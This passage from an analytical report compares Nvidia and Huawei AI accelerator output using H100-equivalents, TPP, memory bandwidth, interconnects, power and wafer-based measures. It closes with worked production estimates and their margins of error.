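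Epoch AI normally compares chips by their rates for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), but the 910C has no native FP8 support, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit rate by the H100's instead. You and colleagues get nearly the same result by assuming that the 910C processes 8-bit integers (INT8) at twice its 16-bit rate, though they found no published rating confirming this. Both methods overstate the 910C's performance on a model that uses FP8. If the chip has to do that work in 16-bit arithmetic, it equals only 0.40 H100e.

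The 950PR and 950DT perform 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, or 0.51 H100e. McGuire points out that Huawei's new chips have a lower TPP than the 910C and suggests this could mean Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips at home. But the 950 supports FP8 and 4-bit numbers, so it runs an FP8 model faster than a 910C that has to fall back on 16-bit arithmetic.

These ratios reproduce Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. With SemiAnalysis's rating for the 910C:

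$$430{,}000 \times \frac{780}{989} + 1{,}070{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 339{,}000 + 541{,}000 = 880{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The usual rating of 800 gives 889,000 H100e, a trivial difference. The exception for the 910C matters much more, because without it the same 1.5 million accelerators would total about 710,000 H100e, a fifth less.

### Why the B300 has more than one conversion rate

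Nvidia usually publishes the B300's ratings for whole systems. According to Nvidia, a server with eight B300s performs 72,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, or 9,000 trillion per accelerator. That is the sparse rating, since Lockwood lists the B300 at 4,500 trillion dense and 9,000 trillion sparse. Using the dense rating, a B300 is worth 2.3 H100e at 8 bits. Mistaking the server's rating for a dense one would give 4.5 H100e.

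The version in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, the GB300, is slightly faster. Nvidia rates the rack at 720,000 teraflops in FP8, or 10,000 sparse and 5,000 dense per accelerator, which makes each one 2.5 H100e. Some published tables mix sparse and dense ratings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense 8-bit rate of 4,500 for the B200, the previous model, and a sparse rate of 10,000 for the B300, so the rate appears to double. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU* gives both generations a dense rate of 5,000.

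What Nvidia did improve was 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 does up to 50% more dense 4-bit operations than the B200, at the expense of INT8 and 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia gives a dense 4-bit rate of 15,000, three times the GB300's FP8 rate instead of the usual two. The GB300's TPP is therefore

$$15{,}000 \times 4 = 60{,}000$$

at 4 bits but only 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 at 8 bits. The export rule takes the higher figure, which makes the accelerator worth 3.8 H100e, half as much again as the 8-bit method.

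A chip without a 4-bit mode gains nothing from this rule, so the gap between it and the newest Nvidia chips widens. One GB300 equals 3.1 of the 910C under Epoch AI's method and 4.7 by TPP. The 950 has a 4-bit mode, but it runs at only twice the 8-bit rate. One GB300 equals five 950s at 8 bits and 7.5 by TPP.

Counting raw operations in each chip's shortest format would widen the gap further. The GB300's 4-bit rate is 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit rate, but each 4-bit operation handles numbers half as long. Nvidia compares the chips this way in some of its marketing, with the GB300 running a model at 4 bits and the H100 at 8.

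Both the 8-bit method and TPP are valid, because the extra arithmetic is useful to a company that runs its models at 4 bits but not to one that trains at 8 bits. The choice can reverse a comparison between chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* uses TPP and finds that in late 2025 a GB300 gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 1.76 times for the GB200, the rack version of the B200. At 8 bits, the GB300's figure drops by a third to 1.55, and the GB200 becomes the better buy.

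The table gives dense rates in trillions of operations per second. The last column is in B300-equivalents (B300e), and IFP defines one B300e as 60,000 TPP.

| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e, Epoch AI's method | H100e by TPP | B300e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| B300 in an eight-accelerator server | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.90 |
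| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 1.00 |
| Ascend 910B | 320 | 640 (INT8) | none | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,600 (INT8, assumed) | none | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The 8-bit rate used for the B300 has to be its FP8 rate, because the chip's dense INT8 rate is only about 165 TOPS. Using INT8 would count Nvidia's flagship as less than a tenth of an H100.

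### Comparing published figures

IFP reports output in B300-equivalents (B300e). It gives the total for American designers as both 3.67 million B300e and 13.9 million H100e, a ratio of 3.79, so it must have used a TPP of 60,000 for the B300. Dividing two published totals like this is often the quickest way to find out which rating a source used.

Two estimates that look very different because they use different units can agree once both are in H100-equivalents (H100e). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the roughly three million dies TSMC made for Huawei equal about one million H100s. IFP estimates that 2.9 million of those dies equal 290,000 B300-equivalents, which is about 1.1 million H100e at 3.79 H100e per B300-equivalent.

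The same multiplication doesn't work for comparing IFP's American totals with Epoch AI's. A Huawei accelerator counts as the same number of H100e by either method, but a GB300 counts as 3.8 in IFP's figures and 2.5 in Epoch AI's. The more B300s a total contains, the more IFP's figure exceeds Epoch AI's, by up to half. The American lead over Huawei grows by the same proportion, so a lead measured by TPP can be compared with one measured at 8 bits only if the analyst knows the mix of chips and can convert them again.

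McGuire's analysis also uses TPP, based on the manufacturers' advertised ratings. It found in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Five months earlier, Blablová and Rahman had put the ratio at three. Huawei's flagship was the 910C both times, and nearly all of the apparent widening comes from the numerical precision used to rate the American chips. The earlier comparison used the B200 at 16 bits. The later one fits a B300 at 4 bits, which gives a ratio of 4.7. At 8 bits, the B300 gives only 3.1.

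McGuire writes in an appendix that TPP leaves out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and that including them would favour the United States further. That holds for the H200, whose 8-bit mode does not raise its TPP. But the fivefold gap already includes the B300's extra 4-bit arithmetic, so adding an allowance for it would count some of the advantage twice.

Growth rates also depend on the unit. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6 times.

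### Gigawatts

Data-centre companies often describe capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. Converting this into H100e requires knowing which chips a site contains and whether the figure covers the whole site or only the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a gigawatt could supply 1.4 million of them if nothing else used power. Epoch AI says a data centre typically needs about twice the rated power of its chips, which lowers the number to about 700,000. Pilz and colleagues report that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has 200,000 H100s and H200s on 300 megawatts, which is close to this estimate at about 670,000 per gigawatt.

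In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that this hardware needed over 10 gigawatts. That is up to 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt, twice the density of Colossus. Some of the difference comes from newer chips, and some from Epoch AI's power figures, which cover only the chips. The data centres would need closer to 20 gigawatts.

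The number of H100e per gigawatt also rises as chips become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system in 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second on 9 gigawatts. That is 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt, more than three times the figure for Colossus. Chinese systems deliver less performance for the same power. IFP estimates that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

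### Quality-adjusted wafers

Some comparisons use wafer output, regardless of which chips the wafers are made into. A 3 nm wafer can hold far more transistors than a 7 nm one, so IFP weights each wafer by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. Using this weighting, IFP estimates a 35- to 38-fold advantage for the United States and its partners in 2025.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Weight | Share of US and partner capacity, 2025 | Share, 2026–27 |
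|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC 7 nm | 89 | 1.00 | – | – |
| TSMC 7 nm | 114 | 1.28 | 35% | 25% |
| TSMC 5 nm | 141 | 1.58 | 37% | 27% |
| TSMC 3 nm | 212 | 2.38 | 28% | 20% |
| TSMC 2 nm | 313 | 3.52 | 7% | 28% |

IFP's shares for 2025 add up to 107%. Scaled back to 100%, they give an average weight of 1.82, so the advantage in wafers, before the quality adjustment, was about 19 to 21 times. The shares for 2026 and 2027 raise the average weight to 2.21, so the adjusted advantage would grow by about a fifth even if neither side added any wafers.

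IFP assumes that all Chinese capacity stays at a density of 89 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process reaches about 113 million. If all of China's advanced wafers used it, the 2025 advantage would fall to between 28 and 30 times.

Transistor density is also a rough guide to arithmetic throughput. N+3's density is 27% above IFP's figure for SMIC's 7 nm process, but the 950 delivers only about 4% more H100e per square millimetre of logic die than the 910C. Huawei used some of the 950's die area to make the chip easier to program, which doesn't raise its peak rate. Unlike H100e, quality-adjusted wafers also include capacity that goes to phone and PC chips, and they don't account for yield or whether there is enough memory to turn the dies into accelerators.

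## What an equivalent unit conceals

An accelerator reaches its peak rate only while all its arithmetic units have data to process. Much of the time they wait for data from memory or another chip, and how long they wait depends on the hardware, the software and the task. Two accelerators that count as the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore do very different amounts of useful work.

### Memory

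A language model answers a query in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it can fetch a weight (a number the model learned in training) and use it for thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. This reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text.

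Huawei's 950PR and 950DT each count as 0.51 H100e. Suppose each holds 80 GB of weights and reads all of them at every step. The 950PR, at 1.6 TB/s, needs 50 milliseconds per step, so it can generate at most 20 tokens a second for each user. The 950DT, at 4 TB/s, needs 20 milliseconds, so it can generate at most 50.

Serving many users at once makes better use of the arithmetic units, because the chip reads the weights once per step and uses them for everybody. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and each user needs two operations on it, a multiplication and an addition. Arithmetic becomes the limit when

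$$\text{users} > \frac{\text{operations per second}}{2 \times \text{bytes read per second}}$$

The threshold is 125 users for the 950DT, 281 for Nvidia's B200 and 313 for the 950PR. The chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user, so the real thresholds are higher, and in long conversations a chip may never reach them.

Memory capacity matters too. The 96 GB and 144 GB versions of the 950DT count as the same number of H100e. But if a model's weights take up 60 GB, the smaller version has 36 GB left for KV caches and the larger has 84 GB, enough for 2.3 times as many conversations.

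Epoch AI has recounted Huawei's output in units of an H100's memory bandwidth (3.35 TB/s), including only what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. For 2026, that is 240,000 950DTs, which equal about 290,000 H100s by bandwidth but only 120,000 by arithmetic. Huawei's output is then 1.4% of Nvidia's by bandwidth and about 0.5% by arithmetic. For 2028, the estimates are 3.2% and about 1%.

Nvidia's lead in either unit is its lead in usable HBM multiplied by how much arithmetic or bandwidth it gets from each gigabyte:

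| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total arithmetic | about 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In both units, Huawei's shortage of memory eases by 2028 and the weakness of its chips becomes a larger part of the problem.

The 1.4% figure leaves out most of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Adding the 950PRs and the models with foreign HBM brings Huawei's total bandwidth to about 3.9 million TB/s, which is between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's, compared with 3.8% for arithmetic.

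### Links between chips

Large models don't fit on one accelerator, so companies split them across many and the chips exchange data constantly. Nvidia and Huawei both group their chips into domains with especially fast links. Epoch AI gives these speeds, in one direction:

| System | Chips in the domain | Link speed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s |
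| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s |

The link speeds quoted for the SuperPoD and Blackwell aren't directly comparable, although the SuperPoD's is slightly higher. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to any other chip at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD, and traffic between distant chips has to share the connections between them. The SuperPoD's 1.0 TB/s is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Judging the whole system requires its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the chips can send data to the other half, which Huawei doesn't publish.

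CloudMatrix's 0.4 TB/s holds between any two of its 384 chips, so it can be compared with Nvidia's figure. For a job that fits on 72 chips, Nvidia's links are more than twice as fast. But between racks, Nvidia's speed drops to 0.1 TB/s per chip, a quarter of CloudMatrix's. Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

A chip can spend much of its time exchanging data with other chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a test of a DeepSeek model on 144 Huawei 910C chips. The model contains many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results took about 36% of each decoding step, even with Huawei's fast links.

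The size of the domain also matters for Nvidia. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports up to five times better results from a GB200 rack than from B200s in ordinary servers when each user receives text fairly slowly, although the two chips have nearly the same peak rate. The rack also ran prefill and decode on separate chips, so its links explain only part of the gain.

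Comparing whole systems can mislead in the other direction. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Huawei's system has almost twice the 16-bit arithmetic throughput of a GB200 NVL72, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory capacity. But it also has 5.3 times as many accelerators, and Huawei's supply of those is limited. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

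### The claim that a 910C gives 60% of an H100

The most widely quoted figure for Ascend's real performance is that a 910C does 60% as well as an H100. The figure traces to an early 2025 post on X by Yuchen Jin, though most sources credit DeepSeek. Jin wrote that inference on the 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance "from developers experience", and that hand-written code would raise it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quoted the post and described Jin as an AI industry figure. A second Tom's Hardware article, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, called him "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" and attributed the result to testing by the company.

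Other accounts of the claim also differ. Qi, writing in The Standard, traced it to an article on the WeChat account AGIHunt and gave the figure as "up to" 60%. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* cites DeepSeek reports that have since been deleted. DeepSeek may well have run a test, but none of these accounts gives the model, the number format or the number of users.

McGuire also uses the claim to support a statement about training, although the original result was for inference. CSIS reported it correctly in March 2025 and added that DeepSeek found the chips unattractive for training. McGuire compares the 910C with the H100 in the main text but with the H200 in an appendix. Those two Nvidia chips have the same peak rate, but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. In a task limited by bandwidth, 60% of an H200's performance would be 86% of an H100's.

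Even the original figure of 60% is hard to interpret. It is about a quarter below the 910C's usual rating of 0.81 H100e, but 50% above the 0.40 rating that applies to FP8 models.

Huawei's own tests were more favourable to the 910C. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports decode throughput of 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations of peak rate on the 910C, and 1.10 on the H100. Multiplying by the chips' 8-bit ratings gives about 1,940 and 2,180 tokens per second, so the 910C reached 89% of the H100's throughput. In prefill it reached 90%, on the ideal assumption that work spreads evenly over the experts. Huawei's engineers had tuned their own system and took the H100 results from other people's software, so 90% is probably close to the best case for that date. The 0.81 in Epoch AI's conversion is a reasonable middle value for inference.

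### Training

For training, engineers usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations needed per token}}{\text{peak operations per second}}$$

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei reached 30.0% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) on about 6,000 Ascend chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% for a team that trained on Nvidia's B300. But MFU is a share of each chip's own peak, and the B300's peak is much higher. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, while an Ascend at 30% does at most 240 trillion, assuming the 910C's full rating.

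MFU also depends on which peak rate engineers use and how they count operations. One experiment in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) implies a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second for each Ascend chip, which seems to mean a single die. Half of the 910C's usual rating is 400 trillion, and using that as the peak would lower an MFU of 30% to 26%. The number of operations counted for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, can differ by a factor of two depending on the counting rules.

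MFU is measured on training runs that worked, so it leaves out the ones that failed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei had trained its own large model on Ascend, so the chips were capable of the work, but DeepSeek's failure suggests that an outside customer couldn't yet rely on them.

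In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a Huawei-led team had used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that is, to refine the model after its main training run. But leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times. An H100-equivalent of Ascend compute is probably less useful for training than an H100-equivalent of Nvidia compute.

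### Live traffic on the 950DT

The best evidence on inference appeared on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek released its code for running models on Ascend, along with data from its live service. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that each Ascend 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, while each unnamed competing card earned 318.1. 赵 infers that the competing card is a B200 or GB200. The typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds on Ascend and 205 on the competing card, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

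The 950DT therefore did 37% as well as its competitor at the same prices per token, though in H100e it's worth only 22% of a B200. Epoch AI had expected Ascend chips to do worse in practice than their H100e suggests, because Nvidia's software is more mature, but the 950DT did much better.

A contributor to 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* read more detailed results off DeepSeek's charts. They show decoding speed with long conversations and the model's experts spread over 64 cards:

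| Users per card | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The 950DT has half the B200's memory bandwidth. With eight users, it achieves far more than half the B200's performance, so neither arithmetic nor bandwidth can be the main limit, and fixed delays in communication and scheduling probably take up most of the time. With more users, the B200's better hardware begins to make a difference. The live service delivers 138 tokens per second to each user, close to the charts' value for 64 users per card. The 93% figure for eight users therefore matters little commercially, since few companies can afford to keep a card for so few users.

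In prefill, where arithmetic should matter most, the 950DT still reached about 37% of the B200's speed. DeepSeek's attention software helps explain this. It runs at 425 trillion operations per second on the Ascend 950, which 赵 reports is 98.5% of what the chip can do, and at 1,350 trillion on the B200. If it uses 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, its speed on the B200 is only 60% of that chip's peak.

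These results depend on an unusual amount of work by one very capable customer. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek's tuning raised decoding speed on the 950DT from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, partly by spreading the model over 64 cards instead of 32. Software also makes a large difference on other chips. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers sped up DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the MI355X more than a hundredfold in under a month, from a starting speed that was almost unusable. The B200's output per megawatt rose by about two-thirds in six weeks, but none of these chips' H100e ratings changed.

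The rating can also be too high. Shan and Patel (2026) found in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in many versions, some with fewer working cores and weaker memory. 钛媒体 uses an official rating of 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the 950DT, while Epoch AI uses 1,000. If every 950 made in 2026 had the lower rating, Huawei's total for the year would fall from 880,000 H100e to about 770,000.

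### Electricity

Patel and colleagues estimate that CloudMatrix needs 4.1 times the power of a GB200 NVL72 and 2.5 times as much power per operation. IFP gives the same per-operation ratio. A B200 draws about 2.17 kW, including its share of the data centre's overheads, according to Shan and colleagues, so it performs roughly one trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. At 2.5 times the power per operation, CloudMatrix would perform about 0.4 trillion.

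How much this matters depends on whether electricity or chips run out first. A one-gigawatt site can power about a million H100e of B200s but only 400,000 H100e of CloudMatrix systems. That would be a serious loss for an American company that has plenty of chips and is waiting for a grid connection. China is short of chips instead. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, all the accelerators Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 2.2 gigawatts, and Patel and colleagues say China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to the US grid's total. The extra electricity costs money, but needing it doesn't reduce the number of accelerators China can run.

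The unit is more misleading in forecasts of American capacity because it hides differences in power efficiency. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, so where power is scarce, a forecast has to account for the efficiency of each generation as well as the number of chips.

### Reliability

In a large training run, one broken part can stop thousands of chips, and Huawei's larger systems have more parts that can break. CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. If each one failed on average once in 100 years (an invented rate), the system would lose one about every five days. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia designed a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, partly because the transceivers made it unreliable.

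Interruptions reduce useful work on any hardware. In the B300 training run, slow starts after each restart cut the average MFU from 21% to 18%, a loss of one-seventh of the useful work. There is less evidence about Ascend. McGuire writes that the chips are known to be much less reliable than Nvidia's, but the evidence given is the 60% figure, which measures speed. CSIS notes a 2024 *Financial Times* report that even Huawei's employees found the chips' software unstable. DeepSeek's live service suggests that the software has improved, but it is weak evidence about long training runs, because a server that fails during inference interrupts only its own users.

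### The case for keeping the unit

Despite these limitations, H100e remains the best starting point for estimating national output. Anyone can calculate it from a datasheet and get the same answer, even for chips that no outsider has tested. A measured speed applies only to a particular model, software version and number of users. An analyst who replaced H100e with measured performance would have to choose among the ratios in the decoding table, and could justify anything from 36% to 93%.

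McGuire argues that total computing power is the best single measure of a country's ability to make AI hardware. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire adds that US government analysts assumed China could link any number of weaker chips without losing performance. That assumption favours China, so it can't explain why their estimates showed China so far behind.

The unit is accurate enough when the gap between two companies is large. The biggest discrepancy in DeepSeek's data is the 93% at eight users, which is 4.2 times the H100e prediction. Epoch AI's figures give Nvidia 26 times Huawei's computing power in 2026. Multiplying the computing power of every Huawei chip by 4.2 would be far too generous, but it would still leave Nvidia with about six times as much.

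Smaller gaps can disappear or reverse. The table compares H100e with other measures:

| Comparison | In H100e | By another measure |
|---|---|---|
| 950DT and 950PR | equal | 950DT has 2.5 times the bandwidth |
| 950PR and Nvidia's H20 | 950PR has three times as much | H20 has 2.5 times the bandwidth |
| 950DT and B200 | 22% | 36–93% in decode |
| Huawei and Nvidia, all 2026 output | 3.8% | 5–6% by bandwidth |
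| The same, Chinese HBM only, 2028 | about 1% | 3.2% by bandwidth |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China with reduced arithmetic throughput. The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* reports that Huawei's 950PR significantly outperforms it. That should be true in prefill, but the H20's faster memory should give it the advantage in decode. An export rule based only on arithmetic throughput would rank the two chips in the wrong order for a company that mainly generates text.

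Value for money also depends on the measure used. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips give the same bandwidth per dollar. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If the $20,000 predates that increase, the B300 now gives more bandwidth per dollar too, at least for customers who can get one.

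## A full calculation and its margin of error

A hypothetical production line shows how the steps fit together. Its numbers are illustrative, though they resemble published estimates for Huawei's Ascend 950. The line processes 10,000 wafers a month, and each wafer gives about 50 good dies of 400 mm², the number that the Poisson yield formula gave earlier. Each accelerator needs two dies, and 80% of packages work. Over a year, the line could make

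$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 12 \times 50}{2} \times 0.8 = 2.4 \text{ million accelerators}$$

Each wafer therefore supports 20 accelerators. At 0.5 H100e each, roughly the 950's rating, the total is 1.2 million H100e.

That total assumes enough memory for every package. Suppose instead that there is memory for only 240,000 accelerators, Epoch AI's estimate for 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. Output then falls by 90%, to 0.12 million H100e. Making those accelerators takes only 600,000 dies, which the line can supply with 1,000 of its 10,000 wafers a month.

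If the fab ran the other 9,000 anyway, it would add 5.4 million dies to a die bank, a stock of finished dies held for later packaging. Those dies could become 2.16 million accelerators once more memory arrived, so a model covering several years has to carry them forward. A real fab would probably use most of those wafers for phone chips instead.

### Exit rates and lags

The calculation assumes that the line runs at 10,000 wafers a month all year. Capacity estimates often give the rate reached at the end of the year instead. If the line opens in January and grows steadily to 10,000 wafers a month by the end of December, it starts 60,000 wafers that year, half of the 120,000 assumed in the calculation.

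Many of those wafers won't become accelerators until the following year. With a lag of five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, only wafers started by the end of July count towards the first year's output. By then the line has reached 5,833 wafers a month, and it has started

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 7 \times 5{,}833 \approx 20{,}400 \text{ wafers}$$

The table shows how much the first year's output depends on these assumptions, if memory is plentiful:

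| Method | Wafers that count | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rate times twelve | 120,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Actual starts, no lag | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Three-month lag | 33,750 | 675,000 |
| Five-month lag | 20,400 | 408,000 |
| Eight-month lag | 6,700 | 133,000 |

The lag is uncertain. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package at SMIC, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. With an eight-month lag, the line finishes so few dies in its first year that logic dies limit output, even with memory for only 240,000 accelerators.

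Analysts also have to check where a lag begins. In its data on American chip designers, Epoch AI counts the logic lag from the finished wafer, because it derives supply from TSMC's wafer sales. That lag excludes the wafer's time in the fab, so it can't replace a lag counted from the start of production.

A lag delays output but does not eliminate it. With a five-month lag, the example line would, even without adding more capacity, complete about 110,000 wafers' worth of accelerators in its second year, more than five times as many as in its first. Once the line has run at a constant rate for long enough, the lag no longer affects annual totals.

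Correcting for the final monthly rate and the lag cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with domestic HBM fourfold. A simple calculation from CXMT's forecast growth, from 5,000 to 30,000 HBM wafers a month during 2026, gives a similar answer. A full year at the final monthly rate would be 360,000 wafers. If capacity grows linearly, CXMT starts 210,000 wafers in 2026. With a five-month lag, and assuming that CXMT built up steadily from zero during 2025, about 106,000 wafers count towards 2026. This is lower than 360,000 by a factor of 3.4, and the lag accounts for slightly more of the reduction than the final monthly rate does. If capacity instead grew by the same percentage every month, the factor would be about 4.5.

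The 240,000 limit already includes these corrections. Without them, it would be about 960,000. Adjusting the 240,000 figure again for the ramp would count the delay twice.

### How errors multiply

Suppose an analyst overestimates wafers, good dies per wafer and packaging yield by 20% each. The result is 73% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.73. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and the typical error in the result is closer to 35%.

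Using an upper limit as an input is especially risky in a long chain of calculations. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafer starts. At 20 accelerators per wafer, even two million wafers would make 40 million accelerators, 50 times what Huawei shipped in 2025. The scanner estimate is a rough upper limit, so it belongs at the top of a range and shouldn't be used as a best guess.

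For the example line, a reasonable set of ranges might be:

| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Output if logic is the limit | Output if memory is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 7,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 1.68–3.36 million | 240,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 29 | 50 | 57 | 1.39–2.74 million | 240,000 |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% | 2.1–2.7 million | 210,000–270,000 |
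| Accelerators that memory allows, at 80% packaging yield | 120,000 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 2.4 million | 120,000–480,000 |

Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their best guesses. The ranges are invented, except the one for good dies. Its low end corresponds to a 20% yield, which Fedasiuk and Torres give as the worst case for SMIC's 5 nm process. Its high end corresponds to the 40% yield that industry insiders estimate for advanced chips made with older lithography, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Neither source gives a die size, so applying these yields to a 400 mm² die is a guess.

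The line can make 850,000 accelerators if all three logic inputs are at their low ends, and 4.3 million, five times as many, if all three are at their high ends, although no single input varies by more than a factor of two. That range is too wide to be a useful margin of error, because three independent inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

Analysts usually find a better range with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, with likely values coming up more often, and runs the calculation. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The range that leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% is a 90% interval.

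Suppose each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and percentage errors follow a bell curve. If memory is plentiful, the 90% interval for output is about 1.2 to 3.2 million accelerators. Its midpoint on a percentage scale is 1.9 million, well below the original estimate of 2.4 million, because the best guess of 50 good dies is near the top of its range.

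Epoch AI uses this method to estimate how much of the world's HBM and packaging American designers consumed. It gives each input a low, a median and a high value, such as $17,000, $20,000 and $22,000 for the cost of a 3 nm wafer. Some draws from these ranges give impossible results, with the designers using more of a component than the world produced. For the whole of 2025, this happens in almost no draws for packaging and about 5% for HBM, but it is much more common for packaging in the first quarter alone. The quarterly figures are less reliable because an error in the lag can easily move chips into a different quarter, but most of them stay in the same year.

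A simulation includes only the uncertainty that the analyst gives it. If the analyst leaves out smuggled memory, for instance, running more draws won't correct the result.

### Which input matters most

When logic limits output, a 10% increase in wafers, good dies per wafer or packaging yield adds 10% to the number of accelerators. The input with the widest range is therefore the most important to estimate precisely. In the table, wafers and good dies per wafer contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and packaging yield contributes much less.

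When memory is the limit, better estimates of logic wafer output and logic yield don't improve the forecast, because an extra logic wafer adds no accelerators that year. An extra memory wafer adds about three, assuming the 16 working stacks per wafer that Epoch AI's forecast for CXMT implies. Packaging yield affects the forecast whether memory or logic is the limit.

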